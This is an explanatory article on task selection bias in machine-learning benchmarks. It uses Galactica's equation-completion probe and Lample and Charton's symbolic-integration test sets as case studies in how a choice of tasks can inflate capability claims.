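# Choosing benchmark tasks that suit a model's architecture: selection bias in machine-learning evaluation

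## What a benchmark result claims and how the choice of tasks can bias it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine-learning models or track progress. Each task is one kind of problem, such as translating a sentence or answering a school mathematics question, with its own inputs, expected outputs and score. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and most readers take the scores as evidence of what the model can do in general. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers picked. If the tasks happen to suit the model, the score overstates its general ability, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

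People usually infer a model's general ability from its score on chosen tasks. For example, if a model answers 90% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, they conclude that it can do mathematics. Such a conclusion about general ability is a *capability claim*. Its *target range* is all the tasks on which it should hold if it is true, which is far larger than any set of questions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

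Psychologists faced this problem earlier when testing traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 445 language-model benchmarks, treating each as a chain: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The choice of tasks affects what psychologists call content validity, or whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon.

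The questions in a benchmark are, as Bean and colleagues point out, a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A random sample also misses the true value, but only by chance, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. *Task selection bias* does not shrink. It is the gap

bias = (average score on the chosen tasks) − (average score over the target range)

in so far as the gap comes from the way someone chose the tasks. Adding a thousand questions of the same kind only makes the wrong number more precise. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's authors chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so the score would not predict performance on larger ones. Of the benchmarks in their review, 12.3% took their questions only from whatever datasets were readily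 available, while 17.1% used any random sampling at all.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) use "task selection bias" to mean the alignment between the tasks a research community puts forward and the algorithms that succeed on them. They studied comparisons between models and found that the ranking changes with the subset of tasks. The gap defined above also applies to a single model.

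### Fit to the architecture, fit to the corpus

An *architecture* is the design of a model's computation, as distinct from its training data. Most language models use the *transformer*, an architecture that relates every element of a sequence to the others through a mechanism called attention. Recurrent networks, an older design, process a sequence one element at a time and update a running summary as they go.

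Developers first train a transformer language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Later training, such as rewarding correct solutions to problems, builds on this. Next-token training suits tasks whose correct answer, such as a standard phrasing, a well-known fact or a famous formula, is a likely continuation of text like the training text.

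Experiments have measured this effect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the cipher works the same way for both. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated such tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model with extra training for reasoning. It scored higher overall but still did better on probable text. Both models are now old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

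A recurrent network trained on next-token prediction should show the same preference for probable text, so the cipher result reflects the training more than the transformer architecture. A task can suit a model because of the model's architecture or because of its corpus, the text it was trained on, and the consequences differ.

Tasks that suit one architecture distort comparisons with others. Most tasks in GLUE (seven of eight, by Dehghani and colleagues' count), a 2018 suite that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding, require a model to relate two pieces of text, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A transformer that reads both texts together can compare every word of one with every word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues argue that GLUE therefore does not separate an advantage in how the problem is set up from a better ability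 to represent text.

Fit between a benchmark and a model's training corpus distorts claims about what ability produced the answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) offers a thought experiment in which a model trained on three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, while a model trained on 10,000 can answer the next by applying a familiar pattern, even if that exact question is new to it. *Equation completion*, in which a model receives the name or the start of a formula and must write the formula out, is an obvious candidate for this kind of fit. Meta used such a test in 2022 to present its science model Galactica.

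To tell whether a task favors a model's architecture or its training data, an evaluator can train two architectures on the same corpus, or one architecture on two corpora, and see which change affects the model's advantage. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model, so they have to reason from the form of the task and what they know about the training data.

### Writing down the claim

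Checking a benchmark result starts with the claim that the score is supposed to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding whether that claim concerns a criterion or a construct, and then stating it explicitly. A criterion is an outcome that one can measure directly, such as passing a particular exam, while a construct is an ability that one can only infer.

The claim "this model knows physics" describes a construct, and it is too vague for anyone to say what would count against it. A usable version might be that, given an undergraduate problem or a set of measurements, the model picks the right principle, reaches a correct result, and notices when the principle does not apply. This version divides the target range into parts, so the evaluator can check which of them a given test leaves out.

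| Part of the target range | Example | Equation completion | Multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a law | Write out the ideal gas law | Covered | Covered |
| Knowing its limits | Does the law hold for steam about to condense? | Left out | Sometimes covered |
| Choosing a principle and calculating | Find the speed of a block after it slides down a rough ramp | Left out | Covered |
| Interpreting measurements | Estimate a spring's stiffness from five noisy readings | Left out | Rarely covered |
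| Finding an error | Locate the wrong step in a worked solution | Left out | Rarely covered |

If a benchmark omits a type of task, its score gives no evidence of how well the model performs that task. A model tested only on recalling laws may be just as good at finding errors, in which case the bias is zero. The evaluator can either run the missing tasks or narrow the claim to "this model recalls named equations".

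People can disagree about who should decide which tasks a claim covers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Making Intelligence* that choosing tasks always involves a judgement about which abilities matter, and that no list is value-neutral. They are right, but a list can still serve its purpose as long as someone writes it before seeing the results. A list written afterwards can be limited to tasks on which the model did well. If a claim is so broad that nobody can list its parts, as with "general intelligence", no finite benchmark will support it.

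### How tasks come to suit a model

Researchers reasonably test a method on tasks where they expect it to do well, such as long documents for a method designed to handle them. The harm comes from *cherry-picking*, which means reporting the tasks or datasets on which a method does well and leaving out others, whether intentionally or not. Dehghani and colleagues observe that researchers often prefer to show only what their method does well and leave failed experiments unreported, frequently for fear of negative reviews. They found the conditions for this in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. The field had no agreed test data or metric, and researchers tended, perhaps unknowingly, to choose set-ups that fitted their models. The practice does not always favour the dominant design. A test of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects became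 more popular after researchers used it to show recurrent networks outperforming transformers.

A development metric can also become a headline result. A team building a model needs a number it can compute quickly to judge progress, and it keeps the changes that raise that number. After a few hundred such decisions, the design has adapted to that kind of task, and the team announces the same number because it has tracked it for a year. Teams seldom publish their internal decisions, so there is little direct evidence of this, but related cases are public. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, now a standard dataset for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, began as an example task in a paper that proposed a new method. Competitors on GLUE accumulated special procedures known as "standard GLUE tricks".

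Research communities do something similar over a longer period. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE's makers collected thirty task proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". Reviewers nevertheless came to expect results on GLUE. Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models had used it. They use the term *community bias* for this pressure from reviewers and readers, who decide which datasets count even though authors are free in principle to use any.

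Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe the resulting loop as path dependence. A model type that does well on the accepted tasks attracts money, software and researchers, which improve it further, while its rivals fall behind for lack of attention. Raji and colleagues give the example of chess, whose prominence in the 1960s drew AI researchers towards deep tree search at the expense of other problems and approaches. It is hard to say how much harm this loop has done, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li concede that nobody knows whether Bayesian models, given equal resources, would match neural networks. The loop is real, but that does not mean a better architecture was overlooked. Abolishing shared benchmarks would not help, because each author would then choose the tasks, as the recommender systems show.

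Ease of grading can also influence which tasks a benchmark includes. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings. These figures alone do not prove that tasks were chosen because they were easy to grade, since some tasks, such as arithmetic, have exact answers anyway. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate a desktop computer, states that some occupations are underrepresented because their work is harder to recreate, host and evaluate reliably. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that agent development centred on programming, away from the categories where most labour and economic value lie. This is probably partly because programs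 can be checked by running them, and partly because the people who build benchmarks are themselves programmers.

### Moravec's paradox as a selection effect

Selection of this sort may have produced Moravec's paradox, the popular generalisation that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for AI, and vice versa. This is stronger than what the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988, which was that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

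In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the paradox reflects which problems researchers find worth working on. A task can be easy or hard for people, and easy or hard for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are dull. They also ignore most tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because nobody makes progress. The remaining tasks, such as playing soccer (easy for people, hard for AI) and searching the web (hard for people, easy for AI), fit the pattern the paradox describes.

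Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four groups, so that human and machine difficulty are uncorrelated. Researchers discuss every task in the two interesting groups, where tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, but only five from each of the remaining groups. Among the 60 tasks discussed, selection alone produces a correlation of (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30), or about −0.67.

Whether it did so in fact is an empirical matter, and Narayanan wrote that nobody had tested the paradox. Some data from the past year allow a partial test:

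- *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measured how hard individual puzzles were for people and for GPT, Claude and Gemini, in five families that included mazes and Sudoku. The average correlation with human difficulty was positive for all three, from 0.59 to 0.72.
- In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76.3% of the tasks that take people longest were also hard for agents, against 44.4% of the quickest ones. Yet only 11.1% of the quick tasks were easy for agents, which struggled with such things as closing a pop-up that moves across the screen.
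- *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, found models and human experts aligned on most tasks. On some tasks where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, however, the models' average accuracy fell to between 30% and 80%. It was lowest, below 30%, on perception tasks, where the experts agreed completely.
- *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) looked at exam questions. Of the third that students found hardest, more than 90% of the 21 models solved 70.4%.

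None of these results supports a general inverse relation between human and machine difficulty, and the first two contradict it for the tasks they cover. The puzzle data are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare puzzles within a family, whereas the paradox compares different kinds of task. A commenter on *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an earlier forum post that makes much the same argument as Narayanan, noted that human and machine difficulty could match almost perfectly within each kind of task and still differ between kinds. The exam result suggests that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, as the forum post concluded, but not that the two are inversely related.

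So Narayanan's argument succeeds against the strong version of the paradox, but he goes too far in saying that the paradox has no predictive power, since perception is a weak point in both *OSWorld 2.0* and *CogToM*. That evidence calls for some caution, because *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately uses difficult tasks. The tasks in his groups also change over time. The forum post listed protein folding as hard for both humans and computers, and another commenter replied that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, erred mainly on cases that were hard for everyone.

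A proper test would need a *sampling frame*, a list of tasks compiled without regard to any model's results, from which evaluators can draw. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, came close by using some 19,000 work tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. But Schaal had language models rate each task on traits that theories, including Moravec's paradox, link to automation, so the ratings assume the paradox and cannot confirm it.

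### Faults that look similar

Several other faults can inflate scores even when the set of tasks is perfectly representative. It helps to ask what change would remove each fault.

If test questions have leaked into the training data, a better score may reflect better ability or memorised answers, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes. Testing with new questions of the same kind will expose this problem, but not task selection bias. A model that has learned to complete equations in general will also complete new ones, even if it can't identify when to apply them.

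A *baseline* is a simpler or older method that researchers run on the same tasks for comparison. A weak baseline makes a new method look like progress when it is not. Dehghani and colleagues cite research that attributed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the study of search, to weak baselines. Running the strongest available baseline fixes this problem. A related fault is uneven tuning, where researchers spend weeks adjusting their own model's settings but leave the competitor's at their defaults. Giving each model the same amount of tuning removes this fault, whichever tasks are used.

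When researchers submit many model variants to one test and report only the best score, that score is partly luck. In the theoretical worst case, someone who sees the score of each earlier attempt can inflate the result by an amount that grows with √(*i*/*N*), where *i* is the number of attempts and *N* is the number of test questions. With 100 attempts on 10,000 questions, that is on the order of ten percentage points. Studies of real competitions, summarised by Dehghani and colleagues, found much less overfitting. A fresh test set removes this inflation, but it does not correct for a design that became adapted to one kind of task during development.

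### When a narrow task is the right one

A narrow task is legitimate when the claim is equally narrow. Raji and colleagues criticize "general" benchmarks but recommend tests of concrete, well-defined tasks, along with suites of test items that map out where a system fails. They give the example of speech recognition, where the benchmark at first had to reflect a practical job and was not expected to measure intelligence.

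Diagnostic tests of a single mechanism deliberately use unrepresentative tasks. Few people need a language model to decode ciphers, as GPT-4 was asked to do in the cipher experiment, but the decoding rule ignores how probable the message is, so any difference in accuracy between probable and improbable messages points to the model's training. A broader and more realistic set of tasks would have made that difference harder to see. The experimenters claimed that the model was sensitive to probability, and its accuracy of 51% on probable messages and 13% on improbable ones supports that. Either figure would be misleading if quoted alone as a measure of how well GPT-4 reasons.

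## Checking whether the task repeats what the model was trained to do: recalling equations

The best-documented use of equation completion dates from November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a transformer language model for science. It came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its corpus held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe giving the model the name of a popular equation and asking for the equation in LaTeX, the markup language scientists use to typeset formulas.

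The test had 434 equations from chemistry, physics, mathematics, statistics and economics. It was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. The team marked the answers by hand, because there is often more than one correct way to write an equation. In their published example, the prompt is "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:" and Galactica continues, correctly, with

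x²y″ + xy′ + (x² − α²)y = 0

The largest Galactica model scored 68.2%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 49.0%, and two open models of about 175 billion parameters each, BLOOM and OPT, scored 21.4% and 8.9%. The test had 434 equations, so the standard error of each score is at most 2.4 percentage points, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Taylor and colleagues ran six such tests of memorised facts, which they call knowledge probes, and Galactica led its best rival by the widest margin on the equation probe. They also used the probes to find gaps in the corpus and decide how to change it, and describe them as "critical metrics during model development". The equation result, which the paper's abstract reports first, therefore comes from a metric that was also used to develop the model.

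*Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science* presents the equation probe as a test of memorisation, not reasoning, and explains that a model must recall an equation before using it to solve a problem. The paper also reports that Galactica scored lower than BLOOM (8.0% against 9.7%) on BioLAMA, a probe of biomedical facts. It tests reasoning separately on MATH, a set of competition problems. Galactica scored 20.4% there, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM and 33.6% for Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on LaTeX text. Anyone who read the whole paper would know what the equation score measured. The abstract is easier to misread because it introduces Galactica as a model that can "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" and then reports results on stored knowledge first.

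Meta also ran a public demo for three days, advertising the model for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and writing encyclopedia articles. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta took the demo down on November 17 after an outcry over plausible but factually wrong text. In a statement reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team said only that they had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still have the models. The outcry is a poor measure of how often the model failed, because people share the worst outputs and ignore the ordinary ones. But people used the demo for tasks that recalling famous equations had not tested.

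An outsider could have run five checks just by questioning the model, without access to its internals. These checks would have shown how little anyone could conclude from the equation score.

### Compare the task with the training objective

An evaluator can write down what the model receives and what it must produce, then check how often that pair already occurs in the training text. Galactica's corpus included Wikipedia, open textbooks and ProofWiki, a collection of mathematical proofs. In such sources, the name of an equation usually appears a few words before the equation.

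Next-token training raised the probability that Galactica gave to each token of the equation, in every document that contained it, and went through the whole corpus about four times. The test prompt then supplies the same kind of words that preceded the equation in training. If the equation has *n* tokens, the probability that the model writes it out in its usual form is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so that −log P = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ

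The right-hand side is the training loss on that passage, so the equation score is close to a direct measure of how well training went on 434 short pieces of text.

The formula also shows why the score can climb steeply as the model gets larger. For an equation of 40 tokens, a 0.99 probability of getting each token right gives a 67% chance of a perfect answer, and 0.999 gives 96%. Galactica's score rose with model size from 0.5% to 20.5%, 41.7%, 51.5% and 68.2%. Slightly better prediction of each token could produce such a rise without any new ability.

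Somebody who understands Bessel's equation can work out that sin(x)/√x solves it when α is one half, explain why it comes up in describing how a drum vibrates, and notice when a changed sign has turned it into a different equation. A model will write the equation in the same LaTeX whether or not it can do these things.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, turned this comparison into a general method. They reasoned from next-word prediction that a language model would do better on common tasks, on tasks whose correct answer is probable text, and, to a lesser extent, on probable inputs. They expected all three effects even when the task follows a fixed rule that has nothing to do with probability. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including the cipher task described earlier, and found all three. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded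 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. McCoy and colleagues later found the same effect of answer probability in o1 on all four tasks they examined.

### Run a lookup baseline

Every system in Galactica's equation table is a language model, so the table cannot show whether the task needs one. Taylor and colleagues ran search baselines for other tasks but report none for equations, which is a strange gap in a paper arguing that language models could replace search engines. On one of those other tasks, naming the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method, Galactica got 51.9% right and a keyword search engine got 30.9%.

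*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the knowledge-probe format, set a precedent by comparing language models with systems that extract facts directly from text. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) added a system that finds relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and picks the answer out of them.

*Mining Mathematical Documents for Question Answering via Unsupervised Formula Labeling* (Scharpf, Schubotz and Gipp, 2022) gives an idea of how well simple lookup could do on equations. The study searched by name for the formulas of some 65 concepts in classical mechanics. Google returned a relevant formula for 68% of them, a lookup in Wikidata (the structured database behind Wikipedia) for 52%, and the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha for 48%. On the physics equations in Galactica's evaluation, Galactica scored 72.4% and GPT-3 41.9%. The comparison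 is rough because the two sets of formulas differ and "relevant" is a looser standard than "correct".

In *Introducing MathQA*, Schubotz, Scharpf and colleagues (2018) tried a cruder method. They took the first formula in a Wikipedia article as the one that defines its subject. In a random sample of 100 mathematical articles, this rule produced a formula for 88 and the right one for 71. The sample included obscure subjects such as holonomy, so famous equations should be easier. But the rule assumes that the right article has already been found. Their complete system, which had to match a name to a database entry, retrieved only 34 of 69 formulas.

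A fair guess is that a lookup would score between 50% and 80% on Galactica's 434 equations. If so, the model had usefully stored much of the material in reference works in its parameters, but it had done nothing that looking up the equations could not do.

The gap between Galactica and the other language models has little to do with architecture either, since all four are transformers of the same general type. The Galactica model with 1.3 billion parameters scored more than twice as high as OPT, which has 175 billion. Taylor and colleagues rightly concluded that the result indicates the value of a curated dataset. They also concede that they did not separate the effect of the scientific text from that of the practice questions they mixed into it.

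### Compare common formulas with rare ones

A system that can work with formulas should handle an unfamiliar formula almost as well as a familiar one of equal difficulty. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, but few people have had a reason to write it down.

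Galactica was tested only on popular equations, by design, so its equation scores can't be used to compare recall of popular and rare ones. The paper's citation experiments do allow a comparison by popularity. The team asked a 6.7-billion-parameter version of the model to name the paper behind each of 1,705 machine-learning methods, and sorted the answers by how often the corpus cited that paper. The model was right 13.8% of the time for papers cited once and 78.6% of the time for those cited at least 500 times. It named a non-existent paper in 54.5% of cases for papers cited once, but never for the most-cited group.

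Equation recall probably follows a similar curve. Wikidata held around 5,000 statements linking a concept to a formula when Scharpf and colleagues counted. An evaluator could draw a few hundred at random, group them by how many web pages mention the concept, and report accuracy for each group. The groups should contain formulas of similar length, because rare formulas also tend to be long. If accuracy fell as the concepts became rarer, that would mean the score depends on exposure. The model might still be able to reason, since people also remember famous formulas better than obscure ones.

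### Rename the variables or rearrange the equation

In equation discovery, also known as symbolic regression, a system receives a table of measurements and must find the formula that produced them. The standard benchmark consists of 100 physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, argue that language models often recall these equations from the variable names and the problem description. If the columns are headed "mass", "acceleration" and "force", for example, a model can answer F = ma without using the data. As evidence, they point out that a small model's error on the Feynman problems fell abruptly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would improve gradually. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), a later paper on equation discovery, avoids the older benchmarks for the same reason.

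One way to check for recall is to keep the data but rename the columns x₁, x₂ and y. A lower score after renaming does not prove that the model was recalling the equation, because a physicist would also use the original names, for example to rule out formulas whose units do not match. It therefore helps to also test the model with the names and the description but no data. The model must have recalled or guessed any equation it gets right in that test.

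LLM-SRBench changes familiar equations while keeping the names of their variables. For 111 of its problems, Shojaee and colleagues took a Feynman equation, swapped the output with one of the inputs and solved for the new output, as in turning E = ½mv² into v = √(2E/m). They kept the new equations within the original range of complexity so that a lower score would reflect unfamiliarity rather than added complexity. The other 128 problems combine known terms with invented ones; one chemical reaction rate, for example, contains kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The best system found the correct form of 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the synthetic ones.

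The team also ran the test without data. GPT-4o-mini, the best of three models, found 7.2% of the rearranged equations, 4.5% of the synthetic physics equations, and none in chemistry, biology or materials science. These low scores are partly a result of how the problems were selected, because the team had already removed any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without data. They therefore don't prove that recitation no longer works.

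Scores published in 2026 are hard to compare with these. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) reports that every method it compared found the correct form for fewer than 10% of problems. *A-SR* (August 2026) and *L2G-SR* (October 2026) mainly count equations whose predictions come within 1% of the data, whatever their form. *L2G-SR* reports the best results so far on all five parts of the benchmark.

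In the older figures in its table, an established search method called LLM-SR did better than direct prompting only where the equations were new. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, both approaches fitted 34.2% of the rearranged equations, but LLM-SR did better in all four synthetic domains (60% against 24% in materials science, for example). The models in the August and October papers have eight billion parameters or fewer, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do on this benchmark.

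### Ask for use in place of recall

Turning a recall question into a question about use can take little effort. *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023) describes PhysWikiQuiz, a program that does this automatically. For example, it takes the stored formula v = s/t, rearranges it with algebra software, and asks how far something travels in 6 seconds at 10 metres per second. It then checks both the number and the unit in the answer. The question still indicates which formula to use, so it tests whether a model can apply the formula but not whether it can choose the right principle.

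In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that can define a concept fail to apply it, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one, so a correct definition is good evidence of understanding. It is much weaker evidence for a language model, which might fail in ways that no person would.

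They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then tested whether it could use them. The models misjudged whether an example was a true instance of the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had to produce examples that met certain constraints and to edit examples, and they failed 40% of the time on each task. Some of the examples involve judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, so part of the error may be disagreement with the annotators. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates are probably lower now. The method carries over to physics with little change.

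Galactica's results allow a similar comparison. Taylor and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions in several of the same subjects, and reported OPT's scores on both kinds of test. The table shows Galactica's lead over OPT in percentage points.

| Subject | Lead on equation completion | Lead on high-school questions | Lead on college questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 45.5 | 26.1 | 16.0 |
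| Mathematics | 79.0 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Physics | 49.5 | 4.0 | 20.6 |
| Statistics | 51.5 | −2.3 | Not tested |

Galactica could write out 52.5% of the statistics equations and OPT only 1%, yet OPT did slightly better on the statistics exam. The exam comparison is not perfectly fair to Galactica, because OPT saw five worked examples before each question and Galactica saw none, and because guessing among four options narrows any lead. Galactica beat BLOOM by 21.8 points on the statistics exam, but its lead over BLOOM was also smaller on exams than on equations in every subject. Galactica was the best science model of the three, but equation completion exaggerated its lead.

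A more demanding version of this check is to have the model derive a result under changed assumptions. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, has 63 problems in which a model must reproduce a published derivation and 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions are altered. Reporting the two scores separately shows how much of a model's success carries over to the altered problems.

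### Where models stand on harder physics

A model that fails a poor test of an ability may still have that ability. Better tests of physics now exist, and the strongest models do extremely well on them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Each problem was run once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded models'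 answers to leading physics benchmarks, also found those benchmarks close to saturation.

The design of Chandra and colleagues' test answers most of the doubts about equation completion. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A model that only looked up the published answer would therefore fail. In one problem, the published calculation is for a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the question is about four dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3, both with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, while Astra adapted them correctly.

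Recall still mattered. Without web search, Astra solved 46 of the problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Several of these problems depend on detailed formulas from papers that the models could not consult, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This supports what Taylor and colleagues said in 2022 about the value of memorised equations, although a model now has to use an equation, not just recall it, to earn a mark.

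The selection was also reasonably even-handed. The organisers asked experts for the hardest problems they could devise and did not discard a problem because a model had solved it. But they relied on people they knew, and they could use only problems with a checkable answer, which are easier to find in some fields than in others. The only problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. This is a form of equation discovery, but the wording of the question also involved a play on terms, and one failure is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

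The result supports the claim that the best models can carry out well-posed research calculations with known techniques. It does not show whether they can decide which question to ask or turn a vague question into a calculation, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the larger part of a physicist's work. Their impression is that current agents are weak at both, but they say they have no numbers to support this.

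## Checking how the test problems were made: symbolic integration

A model that completes famous equations is repeating text from its training data. Symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula F(x) whose derivative is a given f(x), seems to rule that out, because a program can generate millions of problems that nobody has written down before. But whoever writes the program also decides, often unintentionally, which kinds of problem it produces, and some kinds suit one solver much better than another.

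In the best-documented case, *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer to do integration as a kind of translation. They wrote each formula as a sequence of symbols, so that 2 + 3 became "+ 2 3", and trained the model to turn the sequence for a function f into the sequence for its integral F. They gave it no rules of calculus. They compared it with computer algebra systems, programs such as Mathematica and Maple that manipulate formulas by exact rules. These programs differentiate easily, but integration is much harder. Robert Risch's algorithm, the best-known method for it, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full.

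Lample and Charton wrote that they expected a neural network to do well at integration because pattern recognition should be useful there. For example, someone who sees an expression of the form yy′/√(y² + 1) can guess that the integral will contain √(y² + 1), although the pattern is harder to spot when y is itself a long expression. This is a good reason to try the method on integration, and also to look closely at which integrals they tested.

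### Three ways to make a problem

Drawing functions at random doesn't work well, because many functions have no *elementary* integral, meaning one built from ordinary operations such as powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. The function exp(x²) is an example. Lample and Charton therefore used three generators:

- In **forward generation**, the program draws a random function and asks an existing computer algebra system to integrate it. It discards every function that the system cannot integrate.
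- In **backward generation**, the program draws a random function F and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and F becomes the answer.
- In **integration by parts**, the program draws two functions F and G with derivatives f and g, and uses the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. If the integral of fG is already in the collection, the rule gives the integral of Fg without any outside software.

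A small backward example starts with F(x) = x sin(x²). Its derivative is

f(x) = sin(x²) + 2x² cos(x²)

The model must then integrate f, and the expected answer is x sin(x²). In Lample and Charton's notation, the answer takes 7 tokens and the question 19. Neither term of f has an elementary integral on its own. The problem has a neat answer only because the non-elementary parts of the two integrals cancel, which happens because f was made by differentiating that answer.

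The same thing happens across the whole dataset. Backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50. Backward generation therefore favours a solver that can recognise a short expression inside a long derivative, which is close to the pattern recognition that Lample and Charton had in mind.

It almost never produces some of the most ordinary exercises in a calculus course. The integral of x³ sin(x) is

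−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x)

To produce this exercise by differentiation, the program would have to generate exactly those four terms and coefficients, or the leftover terms would not cancel. Lample and Charton pointed this out and added integration by parts as a way to generate such problems.

### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton used 500 backward problems for their headline comparison. The transformer solved 98.4% with a single answer per problem, against 84.0% for Mathematica, 67.4% for Maple and 65.2% for Matlab. The standard error of the 14-point gap to Mathematica is under two points, so luck does not explain it. The 30-second limit they set for Mathematica on each problem does not explain it either. With three minutes, Mathematica solved 84.6%, and solving every problem it was still working on would have raised that to at most 86.2%. Lample and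 Charton did not specify which training data produced the 98.4%, but this hardly matters, because every version of the model whose training data included backward problems scored at least 98.1% on them.

One of the problems that Mathematica failed to solve shows how much can depend on the way a problem is written. The answer was arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Its derivative has 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)² under a square root, but the test problem had this expression multiplied out, as −16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1. Mathematica could not solve the problem in that form, but it could after Lample and Charton restored the square.

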